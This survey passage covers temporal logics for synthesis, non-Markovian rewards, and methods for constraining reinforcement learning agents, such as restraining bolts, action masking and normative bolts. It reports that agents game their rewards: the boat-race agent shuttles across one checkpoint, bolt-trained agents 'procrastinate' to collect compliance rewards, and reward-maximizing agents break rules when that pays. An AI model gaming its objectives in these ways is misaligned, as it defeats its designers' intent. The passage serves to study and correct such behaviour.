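*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* responds by applying LTLf formulas to the finite prefixes of an infinite trace. LTLf+ has four ways of saying which prefixes must satisfy the formula. A prefix satisfies G(r → F g) if no request is pending at its end, so this one formula yields four different requirements:

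| Quantifier | Prefixes that must satisfy the formula | Result for G(r → F g) |
|---|---|---|
| ∃ | at least one | at some point, no request is pending |
| ∀ | all | every request gets a grant at the same instant |
| ∀∃ | infinitely many | every request gets a grant, at once or later |
| ∃∀ | all but finitely many | from some point on, no request is ever left waiting |

The ∀∃ version means the same as the LTL formula G(r → F g) on an infinite trace. The ∃ version corresponds to ordinary LTLf synthesis, where one satisfying prefix is enough.

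The four quantifiers match the guarantee, safety, recurrence and persistence classes of properties that Manna and Pnueli described in 1990. Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" gives LTLf+ the full expressive power of LTL. For synthesis, each LTLf formula inside the LTLf+ formula still becomes a DFA, and the game is played on the product of these DFAs. The winning condition now depends on which kinds of states the play visits infinitely often. Synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete.

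However, deciding whether an LTLf+ formula is satisfiable is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it can require exponential memory, whereas LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. The related logic PPLTL+, which applies backward-looking PPLTL formulas to the prefixes, has PSPACE-complete satisfiability and needs only singly exponential time for synthesis.

*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) presents LydiaSyft+, the first synthesis tool for both logics. Formulas that use only ∃ and ∀, called obligations, are easier than the rest. De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) solve the games for obligations in linear time once the automaton is built, and in small-scale tests their method was about as fast as ordinary LTLf synthesis. Obligations are also common in practice. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) found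 at least 262 obligations among the 959 distinct LTL specifications in SyntComp's collection, and extended the MTBDD method to handle obligations.

### Translating LTL into LTLf+

The paper that introduced LTLf+ proved that every LTL formula has an equivalent in the new logic but gave no translation. Weinhuber and colleagues supplied one in 2026. They begin with a normal form that Javier Esparza, Rubén Rubio and Salomon Sickert published in 2024. It lists the possible long-run behaviours of a trace, defined by which parts of the formula hold infinitely often and which hold forever from some point on. For each behaviour, it contains a simplified version of the original formula and a check that the trace behaves that way. Each of these pieces translates into LTLf+ in linear time.

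The difficult pieces are those of the form GF σ, where a finite stretch of the trace is enough to confirm σ. Suppose σ means "an order now and a delivery later", and a trace has one order, at the first instant, and a delivery at every later instant. σ holds only at the first instant, so GF σ is false. But ∀∃ σ is true, because once a prefix contains the order and a delivery, every longer prefix does too. Requiring a delivery at the end of the prefix does not help, since the single order can be paired with infinitely many deliveries.

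Weinhuber and colleagues therefore count a prefix only if it ends where some occurrence of σ is first confirmed. Each order then accounts for one prefix, so infinitely many prefixes require infinitely many orders.

The translation is linear only in the length of the normal form, which can be exponentially longer than the original formula. This extra length does not add a third exponential to the size of the deterministic automaton, because the normal form has exponentially many pieces but each piece is short. The translation lets DFA minimization be used on problems stated in LTL, which could speed up synthesis considerably. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented the translation but left the practical synthesis pipeline to future work, so it is not yet known whether it can compete with Strix or SemML.

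### Rewards that depend on the past

In a synthesis game, the environment is an opponent. A Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the opponent with probabilities, which makes more tasks achievable. For example, no strategy in the game can force F r (a request eventually arrives), but if a request arrives with probability 0.1 at every instant, F r holds with probability 1.

Rewards in an MDP depend only on the current state and action, so a designer cannot directly reward a robot for bringing coffee only when someone has asked for it. Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove addressed this in 1996 with formulas about the past. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi used LTLf and LDLf in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (2018), which developed their preliminary 2017 paper.

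The designer pairs each formula φᵢ with a number rᵢ, and the agent receives rᵢ at every instant at which the trace so far satisfies φᵢ. Such a reward is non-Markovian, because it depends on the history. To make it Markovian, Brafman and colleagues add the states of the formulas' DFAs to the state of the MDP:

- **States:** a state of the new MDP is a tuple (s, q₁, …, qₘ), where s is a state of the original MDP and qᵢ is the current state of the DFA for φᵢ.
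- **Transitions:** the new MDP moves from s to s′ with the same probability as the original, and each DFA moves to the state that its own rules dictate.
- **Rewards:** the agent receives the sum of the rᵢ whose DFAs have just reached an accepting state.

The DFA states record everything about the past that affects the formulas, so the rewards no longer depend on the rest of the history. Any standard MDP algorithm can then compute an optimal policy.

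As an example, suppose a robot moves between a kitchen, a corridor and an office, with the corridor in the middle. It earns 10 for bringing coffee from the kitchen to the office. The formula

F(kitchen ∧ X(¬office U (office ∧ last)))

is true when the robot is in the office and has been in the kitchen since its previous office visit. Its DFA has the states "empty", "carrying" and "delivered", of which only "delivered" is accepting. (In this example, the DFA reads each location as the robot enters it.)

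A move from the corridor to the office succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. All other moves succeed. The expected immediate reward for trying to enter the office is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it does not. In the original MDP, the state and action are the same in both cases, so a Markovian reward must be the same too. The product has separate states (corridor, carrying) and (corridor, empty). Only five of its nine pairs can occur because, for example, a robot in the kitchen is always "carrying".

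The best action depends on the added state too. Suppose only the first delivery counts and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. The value V of (corridor, carrying) satisfies V = 8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 9.76. A robot in (corridor, empty) should first go to the kitchen and back, which takes two steps, so the value of (corridor, empty) is 0.9² × 9.76 ≈ 7.90.

The simpler formula F(kitchen ∧ F office) stays true once the robot has made a delivery, so the robot would receive a reward of 10 at every later instant, even if it did nothing more. Each formula's DFA multiplies the number of states in the MDP, so ten formulas with three-state DFAs can make the MDP up to 3^10 = 59,049 times larger. Minimizing the DFAs and dropping unreachable combinations often helps.

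### De Giacomo's motive

De Giacomo set out the aim behind much of this research in WhiteMech ("White-box Self-Programming Mechanisms"), a project he led with funding from the European Research Council. He wants machines to compute their own behaviour from a goal and a model of their environment, instead of learning it from data as black-box systems do. The behaviour should have formal guarantees and be in a form that people can analyse.

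Synthesis fits this aim well, because computing Win proves that the strategy satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. But the guarantee is useful only if the formula and the model are right. Given the formula GF *charging* from the earlier example, LTLf synthesis can correctly produce a robot that charges for one instant and then stops.

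## From 2018: constraining learning agents

Solving the product MDP requires knowing its probabilities and rewards. A reinforcement learning agent does not know them and has to improve its policy by trying actions and observing the results. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals*, extended the product construction to such agents. The next year they named the method the "restraining bolt", after the Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do.

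### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent and a bolt that observe different features of the same world. The agent has its own features, actions and rewards. The bolt has separate propositions, a set of LTLf or LDLf formulas over them, and a reward for each formula.

One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where it is and where the items and people are, and it earns a reward for each delivery. Without a bolt, it learns to bring anything to anyone by the shortest path. The bolt's formula requires that every guest get exactly one drink and one snack, and that no minor get alcohol. The robot can't check this because it doesn't know who each guest is, how old they are or what they have already received.

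After each action, the bolt updates its formulas' DFAs and gives rewards as in the product MDP. It also passes the DFA states to the agent as extra features, so that the agent can behave differently before and after serving a guest. The agent does not see the propositions. The bolt requires no model of the world or the agent, only a rough estimate of the size of the agent's own rewards, so designers can attach the same bolt to different agents. In a shorter version, *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the agent's features are low-level and the bolt's are high-level and symbolic.

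### Breakout, Sapientino and a cocktail party

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the bolt in simulation with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. They also gave part of the bolt's reward early, for progress through the DFA, to speed up learning.

| Task | Rule | Training time | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks, paddle moves and fires | clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes | columns cleared in order |
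| Breakout, 4×5 bricks, paddle only moves | the same | 1 hour | columns cleared in order |
| Sapientino, robot moves in any direction | visit two cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | 3 minutes | 14 |
| Sapientino, robot has to turn | visit all three cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | 1 hour | 21 |
| Cocktail party, two guests | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes | 4 |

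The party robot found a policy that followed the rule after about one minute. The researchers chose the training time limits so that the agent would always find such a policy. These limits show that the tasks can be learned, but not how quickly or reliably an agent would learn a new one.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. If cᵢ means "column i is clear", one way to write the rule for n columns is

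(¬c₂ U c₁) ∧ (¬c₃ U c₂) ∧ … ∧ (¬cₙ U cₙ₋₁) ∧ F cₙ.

Sapientino is a children's game in which a robot moves around a board with seven colours, three cells each, and beeps to mark a visit. Suppose red comes first, and let vⱼ mean "the robot beeps on red cell j". The formula that De Giacomo and colleagues print for visiting two red cells has three parts:

- ¬beep U (v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ v₃): the first beep is on a red cell.
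- G(vⱼ → X G ¬vⱼ) for every j: the robot never beeps on the same red cell twice.
- G(vⱼ → X(¬beep U "a beep on another red cell")) for at least one j: after red cell j, the next beep is on a different red cell.

The third part is too weak. If the robot never visits red cell 2, the condition for j = 2 is automatically true, so a single beep on red cell 1, followed by a step without a beep, satisfies the whole formula. The target score of 14, which is two cells for each of seven colours, suggests that the experiment used the intended rule.

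De Giacomo and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the agent will follow the rules, either during training or afterwards. A bolt can require something impossible, and an agent that maximizes its total reward will break a rule if that increases the total. Verifying the trained policy would require a model of how actions affect the bolt's propositions, which the method was designed to avoid. The bolt therefore lacks the formal guarantees that WhiteMech aimed for.

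### A gap in the main theorem

The main theorem of the 2019 paper is that the agent can find an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (q, s), where q stands for the DFA states and s for the agent's own state. The agent would then not need to remember earlier observations.

The proof starts from the full state (q, s, ℓ), where ℓ is the truth values of the hidden propositions, and argues that ℓ makes no difference to the value of a state. To do so, it replaces

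P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) with P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

The justification is that q′ follows from q and ℓ′, without ℓ. That is correct, but ℓ′ and s′ can themselves depend on ℓ.

Suppose a door has two buttons, and a hidden coin flip at the start decides which one opens it. The bolt gives a reward of 1 for satisfying F *open*. The agent observes no change until the door opens, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much.

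- Trying one button and then the other is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.
- Always pressing the same button is worth 0.5.
- Choosing a button at random each time has a value V that satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 0.91.

A policy based only on (q, s) must treat every instant before the door opens the same way, so it cannot switch buttons after the first attempt. The best such policy is the random one, and it does not reach 0.95.

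The theorem holds under the added condition that P(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ, a) is the same for every ℓ. That is, given the DFA states and the agent's state, the hidden propositions must not affect what the agent observes next. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If the agent could observe which buttons it had already tried, it could reach 0.95 even though the coin still mattered.

The party robot can meet the condition if the same guests always sit in the same places. If the guests change between episodes, the robot cannot know in advance which are minors. Breakout does not meet the condition, because whether the ball bounces depends on whether a particular brick is still there, and the agent cannot determine that from the ball's position and the number of cleared columns. The Breakout agents learned the rule anyway, so the method can work where the theorem does not apply.

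### Allowing only safe actions

A bolt can make breaking a rule unprofitable, but the agent can still do it. *Action masking* removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), write the conditions for each action in PPLTL, whose formulas look backwards from the latest instant. PPLTL has two basic temporal operators:

- Y φ ("yesterday") means that there is a previous instant and φ was true at it.
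- φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some instant up to now, and φ has been true at every instant after that one.

Updating the truth values of these formulas takes little computation. For example, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous instant. The mask only has to store one truth value for each part of a formula, however long the trace becomes.

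The designer writes one formula for each action, and the agent can take the action only when its formula is true. One example is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never be empty or full, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Varricchione and colleagues give these formulas:

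- Open: level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → Y close ∧ Y Y close)
- Close: level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → Y open ∧ Y Y open)

The formulas are flawed because they can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the agent opens the valve at level 93. One second later, the level may be 95, which is too high for "open", but "close" is not available either because the valve has been open for only one second. The same can happen after closing the valve at level 4. Ignoring the level limits until the three seconds are over would solve the problem. The limits already leave enough room for this, since three seconds of filling raise the level from 93 to at most 99.

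Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained with a mask can learn the best policy that obeys the mask's rules, and that it never breaks those rules, even during training. The proof assumes that at least one action is always permitted. As the tank example shows, this assumption is easy to violate. The rules protect people only if the formulas correctly describe what is safe. Unlike a bolt, the mask gives the agent access to the propositions in its formulas. This avoids the gap in the bolt's theorem, but the party robot now needs information about which guests are minors.

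The main alternative to a mask is a *shield*, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018. A shield's designer states a rule for the system as a whole, such as "the tank is never full", and an algorithm finds which actions are safe by solving a game against the environment. This requires a simplified model of the environment and takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A mask doesn't need such a model, and it adds a number of features proportional to the length of its formulas, so the number of states grows at most exponentially.

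This saving comes partly from having the designer calculate limits such as 93 and 4 by hand. Varricchione and colleagues also prove that a mask can reproduce any shield if it can observe the states of the shield's model. But they give no bound on the length of the resulting formulas, so the theorem does not show that masks always need less computation.

They compared a mask with a bolt on a four-guest version of the cocktail party, in ten runs of 4,000 episodes. The masked agent earned more reward and learned to complete its deliveries sooner. The agent with the bolt broke the safety rule a median of 164.5 times, whereas the mask made violations impossible.

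The second test was a boat race in which an agent was supposed to sail clockwise around a track. It gets 3 points for reaching a checkpoint in the right direction and loses 1 point per step, so it can score well by moving back and forth across one checkpoint. An ordinary learning agent did this and made no net progress. With a mask, the agent learned to sail the laps correctly and reached the best possible performance of 100. However, the mask's formulas already contain the correct direction. For instance, they let the boat move west only if its last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one.

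### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Many rules for agents are norms, such as laws and social conventions, which an agent ought to follow but can break. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), found that the original bolt handles conditional norms badly. A formula such as G(β → α), "whenever β, do α", is true as long as β never happens. If a bolt rewards satisfying this formula, the agent receives a reward at every step for doing nothing wrong, so it may delay its task to collect more.

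In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for delivering it to a market, but must not take wood from trees. With a discount of 0.9, the merchant obeys only if the reward for compliance is above 103.1 per step. It finishes its journey, instead of staying among bandits to collect rewards, only if the reward for compliance is below 59.99, so no reward meets both conditions.

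In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld call this "procrastination" and compare it to a car that earns rewards for stopping for pedestrians even when there are none.

Their *normative restraining bolt* instead attaches a penalty to a formula for the violation, F(β ∧ ¬α). Once true, this formula stays true, so the bolt resets the DFA after each violation to avoid punishing the agent forever. For exceptions, it adds a reward that cancels the penalty.

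Separate penalties can also specify what an agent should do after breaking a norm. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. It could not avoid the first dangerous area, so it handed over its goods there, and it went around the second. In another test, a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline led it to take a shorter, less profitable route to the market.

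### Ranking norms

The researchers had to find these penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) identified further weaknesses of the method: conflicts between norms were hard to resolve, any change to the norms required retraining, and an optimal policy was not guaranteed to minimize violations.

Their new version treats each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The optimal policy then minimizes violations of the first norm, minimizes violations of the second as far as the first allows, and so on, with the agent's own task last. Violations are discounted, so later ones count less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count for about 0.70, less than one violation now.

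In one test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding danger. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 and 57.5. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area in its way but avoided the next. When it had only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Calculating the two penalties took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

The agent also keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm without retraining. These estimates assume that the agent still follows its old policy, so recombining them gives a reasonable new policy, but not necessarily the best one.

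### Norms in Pac-Man

This algorithm requires far too much computation for large environments. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore combined normative bolts with neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), and searched for good penalties by training agents with different ones. They used the standard algorithms DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

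They also dropped the strict ranking of norms. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car's best policy is to stay in the garage, since any trip carries some risk. Their search instead accepts slightly more violations of a high-ranking norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lower one.

The test was a small version of Pac-Man with two norms: eat no ghosts, and eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. When both apply, they conflict, and the second has priority. The results are averages over 20 trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games:

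| Norms in force | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten against the first norm, per game | Games without the early ghost | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| eat a ghost early | PPO | – | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| both | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| both | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |

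PPO handled the conflict well, usually eating only the one ghost it had to. DQN mostly failed to do this. On the first norm alone, both algorithms had fewer violations than two earlier methods, which averaged 0.06 and 0.19 per game.

Agents that learned from screen images could follow single norms, but training failed when the two norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay before the penalty for not eating a ghost. They also assume that the bolt always receives correct information about events such as which ghost Pac-Man ate. In a real environment, a perception system would have to supply this information, and its mistakes would cause wrong or missing penalties.

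### Formulas in the training objective

Some agents learn only from recorded data. One approach uses transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a sequence of states, actions and rewards piece by piece. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues add LTLf formulas to the training of such models without changing the rewards.

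During training, the model generates sample traces, and a probabilistic version of the formula's DFA estimates how likely these traces are to satisfy the formula. The negative logarithm of this estimate is the logic loss, L_φ. Training minimizes αL_φ + (1 − α)L_D, where L_D measures how badly the model predicts the recorded data and α sets the weight of the logic loss.

They tested two models in a small grid where the agent must avoid bombs and reach a goal. Without the logic loss, the first model, a Decision Transformer, always hit a bomb. Values of α up to 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6 the model avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached a goal every time.

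The second model, a Trajectory Transformer, improved much less. The share of its traces that avoided bombs rose from 35.3% to 49.9%, and the share that also reached a goal rose from 1.8% to 4.7%. Ansarifard and colleagues do not know why the two models differ so much. Even in a small grid, adding a correct formula to the training objective did not ensure that the trained agent followed it.
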